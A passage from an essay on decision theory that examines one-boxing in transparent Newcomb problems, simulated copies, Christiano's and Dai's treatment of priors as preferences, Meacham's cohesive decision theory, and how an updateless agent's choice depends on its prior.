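Suppose instead the bookmaker sells to everyone who sees a full box, copies included, and charges every purchase to the real chooser. The ticket pays $1,000 if the buyer is looking at real money. In 100 rounds with a simulating predictor and an agent that one-boxes, 100 copies and 99 real choosers buy tickets, and 99 of the tickets pay. The purchases break even at about $497 a ticket, which is also what an agent should offer if it is 49.7% confident that it is real. At $600 a ticket, the real choosers would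 lose $20,400 in total, so the agent is right to refuse.

Now suppose the predictor uses a profile and the agent adopts the same credences. Only the 99 real choosers meet the bookmaker, and they would make a total profit of $39,600 by buying the ticket at $600. But the agent's credences assume a population of buyers half of whom don't exist, so it turns the ticket down, thinking that it is probably a prediction and that its purchases will be charged to the real chooser.

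The agent can avoid this loss by reasoning that a prediction in a file never buys anything, so the purchase will cost nothing if the agent is the prediction. It then buys the ticket, and the theorem about generalised generalised thirding supports this choice because buying is part of the best policy. But the agent is now supposing that the thing in the file chooses between boxes and not between tickets. Since the agent is talking to a bookmaker, it has excellent evidence that it isn't in the file. It avoids the loss only by treating its credence as a tool for calculating the best policy, which UDT calculates without that credence.

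In practice, an agent may not know how the predictor works, so it can have some doubt without distorting its beliefs. Suppose it assigns a 5% probability to the predictor using a simulation and 95% to it using a profile, with 99% accuracy either way. If the agent expects to one-box, then by SIA, on seeing a full box it should have a credence of about 4.8% that it is the simulated copy. That is more than enough to make it one-box when the prize is $1 million. If the prize were $10,000, it would need a credence of 10%, so it would take both boxes.

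At very low chances of simulation, Drescher's worry comes true. Suppose the chance is one in 10,000, with the usual million in the box. An agent that expects to one-box is then only about 0.01% confident that it is the copy, so under CDT it should take both boxes. But if it expects to take both, a full box is so surprising that its confidence that it is the copy rises to about 1%, and under CDT it should take one. It can't settle on either act, although the predictor is just as accurate and one-boxing is still the better policy by the prior.

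### Why would anyone simulate the agent?

Even a copy with warranted doubts about whether it is real needs a view about what the simulation is for. A reverse predictor might simulate people in front of a full box and reward only those who take both. If the agent is a copy inside that predictor, one-boxing costs the real chooser about a million dollars. Let *a* be the agent's credence that it is a copy run by the usual predictor, and *b* its credence that it is one run by the reverse predictor. If *a* and *b* are equal, the million-dollar stakes nearly cancel, and the extra $1,000 favors two-boxing. One-boxing requires *a* to exceed *b*, though a difference of 0.1 percentage points is enough.

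The agent has some evidence about which predictor it faces. Someone has told it the full-box rule, and the usual predictor only needs to describe the game truthfully to its copies, while the reverse predictor would have to deceive them. But a copy's memory of hearing the rule also comes from the simulator, so the agent needs some estimate of how often simulators lie. An updateless agent also has to consider the reverse predictor, since its policy affects what that predictor does. The causal agent has more trouble setting the question aside, because its whole case for one-boxing depends on who might be simulating it and why.

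### Selfish copies

Readers of Aaronson's later lecture notes, *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, asked what the simulated person finds on opening the box, and why the predictor wouldn't just end the simulation once it had its answer. These questions matter if the agent cares only about itself. If the simulation ends with the choice, the copy gets nothing whatever it chooses. If the simulation continues, the copy may get to enjoy its simulated money, and it would want the extra $1,000, as a real agent would. Two-boxing is therefore never worse for a selfish agent, and is better if the agent is real, however confident it is that it is the copy.

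Cooper and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the agent a single utility function over final outcomes, which it keeps at every point where it might find itself. That suits a program whose goal is to fill a certain bank account. It's less obviously true of people, whose concern for themselves usually follows whoever they take themselves to be. A person told that she was one of two copies, and that the other would inherit her house, might not feel that she still owned it. (The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes caring about one's copies central to his own account of updateless behavior.)

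Very little sympathy is enough, though. An agent with even odds of being the copy should take one box if it values a dollar for the real chooser as much as a little over a tenth of a cent for itself. An agent with no sympathy takes both boxes even if its doubts about who it is are entirely accurate, and its real counterpart will very probably find the large box empty.

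## Caring about what did not happen: the prior as a preference

Someone who cares only about himself can be right about every fact in front of him and still take both boxes. Paul Christiano builds on this in *Decision theory and dynamic inconsistency* (2022). He proposes that EDT and UDT agents differ mainly in what they want, and need not differ in what they believe or how they make decisions. His proposal concerns only updatelessness, which he treats as separate from the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning in the interview *Christiano decision theory excerpt*.

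Advocates usually present UDT differently. In *Updateless Decision Theory*, abramdemski and JoshuaFox describe it as a remedy for *dynamic inconsistency*, or desires that conflict over time. Their example is someone who likes $100 in a week as much as $200 in two weeks, but would much rather have $200 in a year and a week than $100 in a year. As the dates approach, that strong preference for the $200 disappears. Christiano agrees that an agent that looks into the boxes and updates is inconsistent in this way, but doubts that this is a mistake.

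### A creature, a bell and two cities

Christiano first imagines a creature that pursues its goals rationally each day and gets new ones at midnight. On Monday it wants to create art and beauty, and on Tuesday it wants to create joy and happiness. On Monday it would like to stop the change, because its successor will abandon its projects. But the creature isn't irrational when it works for joy on Tuesday, and it has no special reason to return to Monday's art. Its choices are the same whether we call it one agent or a series of agents.

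He then argues that people are like this too. Suppose that at 7 a.m. he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8. If one possible Paul has to stub his toe, he doesn't mind whether it is the one who hears the bell or the one who hears silence. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much rather it were the one who heard silence.

A natural objection is that Christiano always cared about what happens to Paul, and only his beliefs about that have changed. He answers it with a different example. Someone duplicates him at 7 a.m. and sends the copies to two cities, and the bell will ring in only one of them. Each copy is indifferent between the two until it learns which city it is in. When a copy hears the bell, its sympathies shift, although both copies are real and it knew about both all along.

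Before the duplication there was one man, who knew that there would soon be two and cared about both. At some point between then and the bell, he came to care about only one. This counts against the view that each copy cared about itself throughout and was merely unsure which one it was. A critic could still say that the man was wondering which copy he would become, but Christiano doubts that there is any fact about this. He regards the remaining dispute as verbal. One can say either that the man's preferences changed, or that they were always about "the real me" and that phrase came to refer to someone else.

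He doesn't claim that every rational mind must work this way. If the copies want money for charity, for example, hearing the bell needn't change anything. Each would still give up $1 so that the other could have $2, since the other can spend it just as well. If there is only one city, people's intuitions differ about whether to keep caring about the people in the world where the bell did something else. For some people, the answer depends on whether the bell was a matter of chance, because if it was, they can imagine copies elsewhere for whom it went the other way.

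### Why he would rather have closed his eyes

Suppose someone faces the boxes under the either-way rule and finds the large one empty. If he wants money only for himself, he has a good case for taking the $1,000, because there is no future in which he has seen an empty box and gets the million. Yet he would have been glad to prevent himself from looking.

Free information is usually worth having. The woman with the umbrella loses an average of $0.80 a day if she never looks at the sky and $0.40 if she does, so looking is worth $0.40 a day. With the boxes, someone who follows EDT can expect about $11,000 if he looks and $990,000 if he keeps his eyes closed, so looking costs him about $979,000 on average.

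This assumes that the predictor foresees that he will keep his eyes closed and predicts what he will do with them closed. If it instead predicts what he would do on seeing an empty box, closing his eyes doesn't help. It also doesn't help if he follows CDT and the predictor has already left, since he takes both boxes with his eyes closed too. Drescher notes that an agent following EDT can solve the problem by precommitting only if it understands the whole situation and has a chance to commit before it learns what the boxes hold.

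Looking does harm here because it leads him to take the $1,000. He could still leave the money after seeing the empty box, but he no longer wants to. In Christiano's account, he used to care about all the possible versions of himself in proportion to their probability. Once he sees the empty box, he stops caring about the versions who saw a full one. He is in the same position as the creature at midnight, except that his preferences changed because of information he could have avoided.

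*Where do selfish values come from?*, an earlier post by Wei Dai, contains much the same idea. Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent. The first agent values certain perceptions. The second has a fixed goal that includes a detailed description of itself. The third begins by caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. The man at the empty box resembles the third agent.

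### How much concern one-boxing takes

If he went on caring about the other versions of himself, he could leave the $1,000 without believing anything false. Suppose he gives the worlds in which he sees a full box a fraction *k* of their original weight, and would one-box there. Under the prior, a policy of also leaving the $1,000 when the box is empty raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, which is worth *k* × $980,000 to him. Without that policy, he would find an empty box and take the $1,000 99% of the time, so the policy costs him $990 on average. Leaving the $1,000 is therefore better if *k* is more than about 0.1%.

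This also changes how Guaranteed Payoffs applies. The agent knows how much money it would get from each option, but if it cares about other worlds, that money isn't all it cares about. Someone who insists that it should take the $1,000 is then assuming something about what it wants.

The agent's concern for other worlds doesn't affect its side bets either. When it sees an empty box, it still refuses to buy a bet that the box is full, because the bet would cost it money in this world and do nothing for the worlds where the box is full.

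Christiano concludes that he is tentatively comfortable using UDT and doesn't find the alternatives very appealing. He no longer finds updating plausible as a fundamental principle of decision theory. But he sees little force in one popular argument for one-boxing with transparent boxes, which appeals to *reflective stability*. An agent is reflectively stable if it doesn't want to change how it will choose later. An agent that plans to take both boxes isn't reflectively stable, which proponents of the argument consider a defect. Christiano replies that the creature with the changing goals isn't reflectively stable either, and that this gives it no reason on Tuesday to serve Monday's goals.

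He thinks his altruistic preferences are roughly stable but his concern for himself isn't. He cares about worlds that seem not to exist partly because he can't be sure his own world is the real one. Someone without that doubt would need to care about worlds they know aren't real.

### Should an agent fix its preferences in advance?

In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Dai asks whether the man in the bell example should alter his mind before the duplication, if he could, so that both copies keep caring about each other. An example Dai gave to a reader who was unsure what was wrong with a selfish agent shows why the man might want to. After the copying, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, a selfish person hopes that this copy will choose the two units, but if the copy is selfish, it will choose the one for itself.

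Christiano thinks the man would want to resolve to keep caring. If his preferences were going to change at random to either A or B, it would be worth giving something up to turn them into a suitably weighted mixture of the two instead. In this case, the mixture is what he already wants. Christiano is less sure that people should generally modify themselves to prevent their values from changing, unless it means giving up very little. He also wouldn't try to undo changes that have already happened.

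Dai leaves that last question open. A machine of the third design would freeze its current values. A person might think the earlier changes were mistakes and try to reverse them, but someone who reversed them all, back to before the first observation, would no longer be selfish.

Another commenter objects that if earlier and later selves are separate agents, fixing the later one's values looks like brainwashing. Christiano answers that the case for fixing them is unusually strong in the transparent-box problem, because the person's present values are a fair compromise among the selves he might become. A third commenter replies that later selves who follow EDT may be similar enough to make most mutually beneficial trades anyway. Fixing their values would then mainly change which of them are likely to exist, and would make some give up money so that others can have more. This commenter still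 approves of fixing them, but a self who gives something up may not feel that he took part in a trade.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, goes further and denies that the earlier self has any authority over the later one. On his view, a person before looking and the same person after looking are two decision-makers. The first should bind the second to one-box if possible, but merely intending to one-box doesn't bind anyone or create an obligation. He compares the rescued hitchhiker to her mother, who wants her to live just as much as she does. If a frail and harmless driver demanded that the mother burn $5 in the city, we would see no reason for her to do it.

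This reaches Christiano's verdict about the later self without assuming that its values have changed. DiGiovanni allows that both selves want the million, but the later one knows what the box holds and sees no way to make the million more likely. He argues that calling one-boxing the better policy means judging by a prior that the later self no longer shares. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks UDT follows from wanting money, but it is less effective against someone who wants the policy to do well across all the worlds in the prior and still wants this after looking. The mother is not such a person unless she too cares about how the driver would have treated her daughter if he had expected a refusal.

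### Who gains from leaving the $1,000?

A commenter points out that if the version of an agent who sees an empty box leaves the $1,000, the versions who see a full box are no better off, only more likely to exist. For example, two agents under the either-way rule might both one-box when the box is full, but when it is empty, the first leaves the $1,000 and the second takes it. The first sees a full box 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time, but each gets $1,000,000 whenever it sees one.

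So the agent must want more of the probability to go to worlds where the versions who see the million exist, as well as wanting each of those versions to do well. People disagree about whether bringing a happy person into existence benefits that person, and the same doubt arises here.

But we can instead identify the versions by whether the predictor reads them correctly. In the world where it does, the policy of always leaving the small box gets the agent $1,000,000, while the policy of taking the $1,000 beside an empty box gets it only $1,000, so someone in that world gains $999,000 from the first policy. In the world where the predictor errs, the first policy gets nothing and the second gets the million, so someone there loses. On this division, the agent is helping one version at another's expense, with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the one it helps. Whether anyone benefits therefore depends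 partly on how we match people in one outcome with people in another.

### Treating facts as moral questions

In *Coherent Care*, Demski suggests a way to place updating and updateless agents on one scale. People are sometimes unsure what they ought to care about, such as whether insects' pain matters. Demski proposes treating uncertainty about some facts about the world in the same way, so that an agent who learns those facts learns what to care about as well as what is true.

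He starts from Geometric UDT, which divides the possible worlds into groups, each representing one possibility for what the agent cares about. The agent's policy must then be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy does better for one group without doing worse for another. If all the worlds are in one group, the agent has no moral uncertainty, and the result is ordinary UDT. If every fact counts as a moral fact, the agent updates completely. Between these extremes, an agent might update on some observations and not on others. It might refuse to pay for the sake of a world where a coin landed the other way, because it wants good results in the real world and learns which world that is from how the coin landed.

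Demski says the details aren't worked out, and the transparent boxes show one that is missing. Suppose one group contains the worlds where the predictor reads the agent correctly and the other contains the worlds where it errs. Under the either-way rule, always one-boxing gives the first group $1,000,000 and the second nothing, while always two-boxing gives the first $1,000 and the second $1,001,000. Neither policy is better for both groups, so Pareto-optimality permits either. Choosing between them requires knowing how much each group counts.

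### Does this solve the problem of the prior?

Christiano's agent inherits its concern from earlier probabilities. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* goes further and suggests that the probabilities measured concern from the start. Dai considers four readings of the weights an agent gives to possible worlds. The weights might be beliefs about which world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds the agent is in, measures of how real each world is, or measures of how much the agent cares about each one.

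Expected utility theory allows the last reading because it multiplies each world's weight by its utility. Doubling a world's weight and halving the utility of everything in it leaves the product unchanged. An agent's choices among policies therefore can't show how much of a weight is belief and how much is concern.

Bets can also mix up belief and preference. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi imagines offering Sleeping Beauty a choice each time she wakes, between chocolate if the coin landed heads and chocolate if a random draw succeeds. If eating and forgetting two chocolates is twice as good as eating one, she is indifferent when the draw has a one-third chance of success. If repeating the experience adds nothing, she is indifferent at about 38%. In *Anthropic Decision Theory*, her correct decision likewise depends on how much she cares about her other copies.

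There is a parallel in the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, which holds that every outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* interprets the weights on those branches as how much a rational agent cares about each. But those branches all exist, so this interpretation gives no reason to care about a full box that exists nowhere.

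Dai leans toward the concern reading because it allows the prior to be arbitrary. A prior is supposed to express complete ignorance, yet any set of numbers seems to contain some information. Many people give more weight to simpler worlds, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a world. But that length depends on the programming language, and complete ignorance gives no reason to choose one language over another. If the weights are values, an agent may be entitled to an arbitrary choice. Dai acknowledges that this adds another hard problem to those people already have about values.

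If priors are values, a critic could ask why anyone should care about unpleasant worlds. One of Dai's readers proposes a "wishful thinking" prior that counts only worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replies that the reader presumably doesn't care only about those worlds, since he probably wouldn't put all his money into lottery tickets even if someone proved that all possible worlds were real. Dai thinks wishful thinking usually comes from working out the consequences of one's prior badly, and people can still make that mistake if priors are values.

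This reply works for people with ordinary concerns, but it gives them no way to correct someone who really has strange ones. Scott Garrabrant, who also treats probabilities as weights of concern in *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, argues that people with different beliefs can still be wrong. But a commenter on the post asks whether someone who cares only about worlds where God exists is certain that God exists, and what happens if God doesn't. Matolcsi has a similar worry. If a friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, Matolcsi wants to be able to say that the friend is wrong, and "you just care more about worlds with Bigfoot in them" doesn't let him.

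For the boxes, it seems better to treat the 99% as a fact about the predictor, and only the agent's continued use of that figure after looking as a preference. This explains how an agent can one-box with accurate beliefs, and why someone who has stopped caring about the other worlds needn't be confused. But unlike Christiano's man, who can keep the weights he had before he looked, someone who wakes up in front of the boxes has no earlier weights.

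## Initial credences: Meacham's cohesive decision theory

An agent that ranks policies from an earlier standpoint has to know which standpoint to use. Gauthier's rule, which requires an agent to carry out a plan that was best at some earlier time, does not specify the time. McClennen's rule specifies it, but only for an agent that actually resolved on a plan. For someone who wakes up in front of the boxes, McClennen's rule recommends taking both, as CDT does. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a rule that can recommend one-boxing even to this person. It ranks policies by the agent's *initial credences*, which on the most natural reading are the probabilities the agent ought to have before any evidence.

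### A theory that names its prior

The rule came out of a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve ever faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her. Each piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking it. She takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have kept her place in Eden and eaten nearly the whole apple.

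Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself, and they think her decision theory is fine. Meacham disagrees. An Eve who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different problem, and a theory's success there doesn't excuse its failure in the original one. It would be a good excuse if every theory failed in the original problem. To show that some don't, he constructs a theory that recommends whatever the agent would have bound itself to do, whether or not it ever had the chance. He calls this *cohesive decision theory*. In Greene's slightly simplified version, it ranks policies by this formula:

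CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

CS is a *comprehensive strategy*, a policy that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. Each *w* is a possible world, u(*w*) is its utility, and ic is the agent's initial credence function. The colon is a placeholder that can be read evidentially or causally. On an evidential reading, ic(*w* : CS) is the initial probability of *w* given that the agent follows the strategy. On a causal reading, it is the initial probability that *w* would come about if the agent followed it. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to the problem at hand.

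This is almost the formula for UDT1.1, but it specifies whose probabilities to use. What the agent sees enters through its current credences, since Meacham defines a decision problem as those credences, the agent's utilities and the acts open to it. An agent looking at a million dollars therefore has to look up the entry for an agent that is practically certain the large box is full. If it persuaded itself to doubt the million, it would look up the wrong entry. Like a UDT agent, it accepts the side bet on a full box.

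Meacham's own formula uses the agent's initial utilities as well as its initial credences. If Monday was the first day for Christiano's creature, which wanted beauty on Monday and joy on Tuesday, it would have to go on making art on Tuesday. A second version avoids this by using current utilities. It also allows for an agent that doesn't know what its initial credences were:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σ cr(icᵢ) × Σ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

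Here cr(icᵢ) is the agent's current credence that icᵢ was its initial credence function. The agent calculates the strategy's expected value under each candidate function, then averages these values, weighted by cr(icᵢ).

Meacham considers three readings of "initial credences". Taken literally, they are the first credences the agent ever had, but he sees no reason to favor the first over the last. He prefers *ur-priors*, the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. A third possibility is the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

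Meacham doesn't claim that cohesive decision theory is correct. He lists one-boxing with transparent boxes, which the evidential version recommends, among its counterintuitive consequences. Another such consequence concerns an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going, even though she believes she will drink.

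### Does the prediction still lie ahead?

Greene argues that the causal reading makes the verdict depend on a probability nobody can supply. If the predictor in the opaque-box problem makes its forecast at noon on July 1, 2017, then adopting a one-boxing strategy before that time would very probably cause the predictor to fill the box, while adopting it afterward would only cost the agent $1,000. Someone who knows the date knows which of these applies. But an agent that ranks strategies by its ur-priors has to set the date aside with the rest of its evidence, so it needs the probability, given no evidence at all, that noon on July 1, 2017 is still in the future.

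Call that probability *t*, and let the predictor be perfect. If the prediction lies ahead, one-boxing gains $999,000. If it lies in the past, one-boxing costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when

*t* × $999,000 > (1 − *t*) × $1,000

which is true whenever *t* is above 0.001. (With a 99% accurate predictor, the threshold is about 0.00102.) This is the same sum that an agent does when it wonders whether it is a simulated copy, with "the prediction lies ahead" in place of "I am the copy". Under the full-box rule with transparent boxes the threshold can't be any higher, since a one-boxing response to a full box costs nothing if the predictor has already left the box empty.

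An agent can miss even a threshold of one in a thousand if the prediction comes early enough. Suppose an agent without evidence would spread its credence evenly over 100,000 days. If the prediction falls on day 200, the agent thinks there is a 0.2% chance that it lies ahead and takes one box. If it falls on day 50, the chance is 0.05% and the agent takes both. The predictor is just as accurate in either case, and one-boxers end up just as rich. Greene doubts that such probabilities have definite values. Even if they do, he doesn't want a theory on which the rational choice changes with the date of the prediction.

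A defender could reply that an agent has its strategy from the start of its existence, rather than adopting it at a particular moment. The predictor examined that strategy, so a different one would have led to a different forecast, even for an agent now living on July 2. Updateless CDT one-boxes for this reason. But a predictor might make its forecast before the agent exists, perhaps from its parents' genes, and an agent with no evidence can't tell whether it faces such a predictor. Greene sets these cases aside, arguing that they test whatever produces agents rather than the agents' decision theories. He also suggests FDT as a way out, because we can suppose that a function has a different output without supposing a change at any particular time.

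On the evidential reading, the date doesn't matter, because following a one-boxing strategy is equally good news before and after the forecast. Greene objects that this reading fails in the smoking lesion case, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking is harmless. Relative to the ur-prior, never smoking is good news about the lesion, so the evidential version seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure. Greene wants a theory that recommends both smoking in this case and one-boxing when the box is opaque. The causal version may also fall short, because it recommends smoking but may not recommend one-boxing.

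Whether smoking is a problem for the evidential version depends on how the lesion works. Suppose 20% of people have it and it makes smoking more attractive to them. Then it changes their desires, which are part of the decision problem, but not their strategy. People whose strategy is to smoke whenever they would enjoy it are as likely to have the lesion as people whose strategy is never to smoke. An agent therefore learns nothing about the lesion from its own strategy, and the evidential version recommends smoking. The objection holds only if the lesion influences which strategy people follow. Greene allows that whether evidential reasoning has a problem here depends on whether some version of the "tickle defense", an argument of this general kind, is sound.

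So with transparent boxes, the evidential version is the better choice for a one-boxer. But whether it recommends one-boxing can still depend on the values of the initial credences.

### A contrary predictor

Suppose there are two possible predictors, both perfect. The usual predictor offers the transparent boxes under the full-box rule. The contrary predictor has no boxes. It predicts what an agent would do on seeing a full box in the usual predictor's game, and sends $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes. Each agent meets only one predictor, and knows which one as soon as they meet.

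| Response to a full box in the usual predictor's game | If it meets the usual predictor | If it meets the contrary predictor | Average if the usual predictor has 60% of the prior | Average if the usual predictor has 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,600 | $600,400 |

If the usual predictor has a share *r* of the prior, one-boxing is the better strategy when *r* × $999,000 is more than (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000, that is, when *r* is above 50.025%.

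Suppose two people, Ruth and Omar, meet the usual predictor. Ruth's prior for it was 60% and Omar's was 40%. Omar would never see a full box if the predictors were perfect, so assume both predictors are right 99% of the time, which leaves the threshold at about 50.025%. Ruth usually sees a full box, and Omar sees one occasionally. When they do, both are certain that this is the usual predictor, that the million is there, and that no contrary predictor will ever pay them. Both would pay almost $1,000 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the box is full. Yet an updateless theory recommends that Ruth leave the small box and Omar take it.

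Ruth and Omar's strategies can't influence which predictor they meet. But what the contrary predictor pays depends on what they would do in front of the usual one, so they can't decide separately what to do with each predictor. Each has to give a predictor they know is absent as much weight as it had before they knew.

An unlikely predictor can matter as much as a likely one if it pays enough. If the contrary predictor sent $100 million, one-boxing would be the better strategy only if the prior probability of the usual predictor were above 99%. An agent that updates can ignore the contrary predictor once it knows which one it has met.

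In Schwarz's closely related case, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon offers an opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. She has put a million in the opaque box if she found that the person would two-box in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Revenge, because her finding wasn't about this choice. People who would have one-boxed in the original leave with $1,000, and people who would have two-boxed leave with $1,001,000. The difference is again a million, so the threshold with a perfect demon is the same, 50.025%.

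Schwarz uses the case to argue against the idea that people should turn themselves into one-boxers in advance, in case they ever meet a predictor. Without more information about the world, he says, nobody can tell whether one-boxers or two-boxers would do better. He doesn't think Revenge is more far-fetched or unfair than Newcomb's problem. Greene's controls don't exclude Revenge, since the demon responds to a predicted act and not to the theory behind it. Greene suspects that no decision theory does best in every case his controls allow.

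A reader of Schwarz's post replies that the two cases aren't equally common. People often decide whether to trust someone by judging their character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while demons who reward the untrustworthy are rare. Schwarz answers that this counts in favor of FDT only if people care about simple things like money or years in prison. Real people also care about integrity, their reputation and the other person, which gives them ordinary reasons to be trustworthy.

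The reader's argument about frequency is good, but it relies on experience, which an ur-prior is supposed to exclude. A strategy can bring some of that experience back by making the agent's choice depend on it. An agent could plan to one-box if it has learned that people reward the trustworthy, and to two-box if it has learned the opposite. This works if the contrary predictor asks what the agent would do after the life it has actually had. If the predictor asks what the agent would have done after a different life, the experience no longer distinguishes the cases, and the agent needs its original weights again.

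### What to forget

The identity of the predictor and the fact that the box is full are both part of the story. If an updateless agent uses the first fact to exclude the contrary predictor from its calculation, but ignores the second while it ranks strategies, it needs a reason for treating the two facts differently.

Perhaps an agent should leave out only the evidence that its strategy could have influenced. The strategy influenced what was in the box but not which predictor turned up, so under this rule Omar would one-box like Ruth. Most one-boxers want that answer, but if the usual predictor has 40% of the prior, an agent that follows the rule averages $400,000 when it could have averaged $600,400. One-boxers defended leaving the $1,000 on the grounds that doing so is part of the policy with the best average. If they relied on that argument with one predictor, they can't easily drop it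 when there are two, where it counts against this rule.

If the agent is to forget more than this, it isn't clear where to stop. The agent could go back to before it looked into the box, learned which predictor it had met, or had heard of predictors at all. A person could go back to her childhood, or imagine a standpoint from before she was born. The weights on the two predictors may differ from one standpoint to another.

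Returning to a person's actual earlier beliefs also brings back her mistakes. A woman who trusted her horoscope at ten doesn't want the ten-year-old's opinions to decide what she does with a million dollars. She would rather consult a wiser version of that child. The wiser child should know about the full-box rule and the predictor's 99% accuracy, but not what the box holds, and perhaps not which predictor is coming. The woman herself may never have known exactly that much, since she may have seen the million before anyone told her the rule.

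In that case nobody has ever occupied the standpoint that is supposed to govern her choice. She can't defend it by saying that she once held those beliefs, or that keeping to them is a way of keeping faith with her past self. She has to say why a set of probabilities belonging to no one should outweigh what she now knows. And even if she can say why, she still has to work out what that standpoint recommends, across every situation she might have been born into. (How much mathematics it should include is a separate difficulty.)

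Agents that follow EDT or CDT don't have to do any of this. As Demski concedes, only UDT needs a prior that the decision problem doesn't contain, so someone has to build that prior into the agent.

### Where the prior could come from

The most literal answer is to use the credences the agent really had. *Taking risks and picking posteriors* (2020), a blog post about rational belief, distinguishes two readings of rationality. On the *doxastic* reading, a person is rational if she actually started with a rational prior and updated it rationally. On the *propositional* reading, she is rational if rationally updating some rational prior on her evidence would produce her present credences. Hardly anyone can remember a first prior, so the propositional reading is much easier to apply, and it may be all we need for judging beliefs.

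To choose updatelessly between one box and two, Ruth and Omar need to know which prior they really had. They can't work that out from the credences they end up with about the box and the predictor, which are the same for both of them and fit a prior of 60% just as well as one of 40%. This brings back Meacham's worry that there is nothing special about the credences an agent happened to have first.

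Meacham also mentions an agent whose first credences already include what is in the boxes, such as a machine created with a record of their contents in its memory. This machine never expected one-boxing to make it richer, so it will take both boxes even if it can bind itself. Meacham adds that if the machine knows how reliable the predictor is, its initial credences are at fault, because they don't match the chances it knows about. Using an ur-prior in place of the machine's actual first credences would correct this.

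With a machine, at least, someone has to supply the prior. Its designer can use whatever evidence she has to estimate how many predictors of each kind there are, and build in that estimate. The prior is then an ordinary belief that she held for reasons before the machine met anyone. But her ignorance may become permanent. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes UDT as always maximizing expected utility by the original prior, and says that UDT therefore doesn't learn, in some senses.

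A designer may also overlook a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that advanced AI systems may commit to a policy before they are aware of possibilities that would have changed the commitment. They propose agents that revise their priors on becoming aware of a new possibility, then use the revised prior to reconsider their plan. Suppose the designer had never heard of the contrary predictor. The machine starts out as a one-boxer. When it later learns that such a predictor was possible, it revises its prior to give that possibility the weight it should have had from the start. If that weight is 60%, the machine becomes a two-boxer, even if it already knows it is dealing with the usual predictor.

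This differs from updating on what it sees, because learning that something was possible isn't learning whether it happened. The proposal handles the designer's oversight well, but the machine now has to find a weight that its designer never gave it, so it needs some other source for a prior.

*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni 2024) argues that "winning", or good performance, offers very little guidance about what to believe. It says we also need principles that don't rest on performance, such as Occam's razor, which favors simpler hypotheses, and the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities equally when nothing favors one over another. If Ruth and Omar apply indifference to the two predictors, each predictor gets a prior of 50%. This is just below the threshold of 50.025%, so Ruth and Omar should each take both boxes, which is worth $500 more on average.

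A simplicity prior might reverse this. In a common version, each extra binary digit in a possibility's description halves its weight. A description of the contrary predictor has to include the usual predictor's game, so it is presumably longer. If it is longer by a single digit, the usual predictor gets two thirds of the prior and one-boxing wins easily. But as Dai found when he looked for a prior that expresses complete ignorance, the length of a description depends on the language. A language with a short word for the contrary predictor could favor two-boxing instead, and it is hard to believe that how many boxes it is rational to take depends on the choice of language.

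Most people who discuss the problem tacitly use the beliefs of someone who has heard the story up to the point where the agent looks, instead of initial credences. That person knows the sums, the full-box rule and the predictor's 99% accuracy, but not what the box holds. These beliefs give the familiar values of $990,010 for one-boxing on a full box and $11,000 for two-boxing. The contrary predictor gets no weight because it isn't in the story.

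However, this depends on the order in which someone learns the facts. Suppose one listener hears the predictor's rule and then hears that the box is full. Another hears that an open box contains a million dollars, and then hears who put it there and why. They end up knowing the same things. But if each decides using the beliefs they had just before the second piece of news, the first should leave the $1,000, while the second, who already takes the million for granted, should take both boxes. A convention could fix the order well enough for a puzzle, since its writer decides what to stipulate, but someone who actually meets a predictor may learn the facts in any order.

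For a machine, the designer's prior seems the best of these, provided the machine can revise it when it discovers something the designer overlooked. A person has nothing so definite. She may have good evidence about how often people reward the trustworthy, but she can't use it to choose her prior if she has to rank strategies before taking any evidence into account.

### Choosing a prior for its answer

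Since the agent's choice can depend on the prior, a committed one-boxer might be tempted to pick 60% over 40% because it gives the right answer. That sounds like the epistemic distortion that updateless theories are supposed to avoid. The usual side bet won't reveal it, because either prior leads to certainty that the box is full.

We can detect this distortion with an earlier bet. Before Omar knows which predictor he will meet, a bookmaker offers him a ticket that pays $100 if it is the usual one. Both predictors ignore the sale. If Omar's evidence supports a probability of 40%, the ticket is worth $40 to him. But if he has talked himself into 60% in order to be a one-boxer, he will pay up to $60 for it, and at that price he loses $20 on average. His credence is distorted in the same way as that of someone who doubts a million they can see, but it is about the predictor, and he formed it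 before he saw any boxes.

He might instead refuse to pay more than $40 and still rank his strategies as though the probability were 60%. Then he has no false belief about the predictor, but the 60% measures how much he cares about the worlds where he meets the usual predictor, not his credence. He would have to defend it as a preference, which he could do sincerely. But he can't also say that he expects one-boxing to do better on average, because the probabilities he bets on don't support that.

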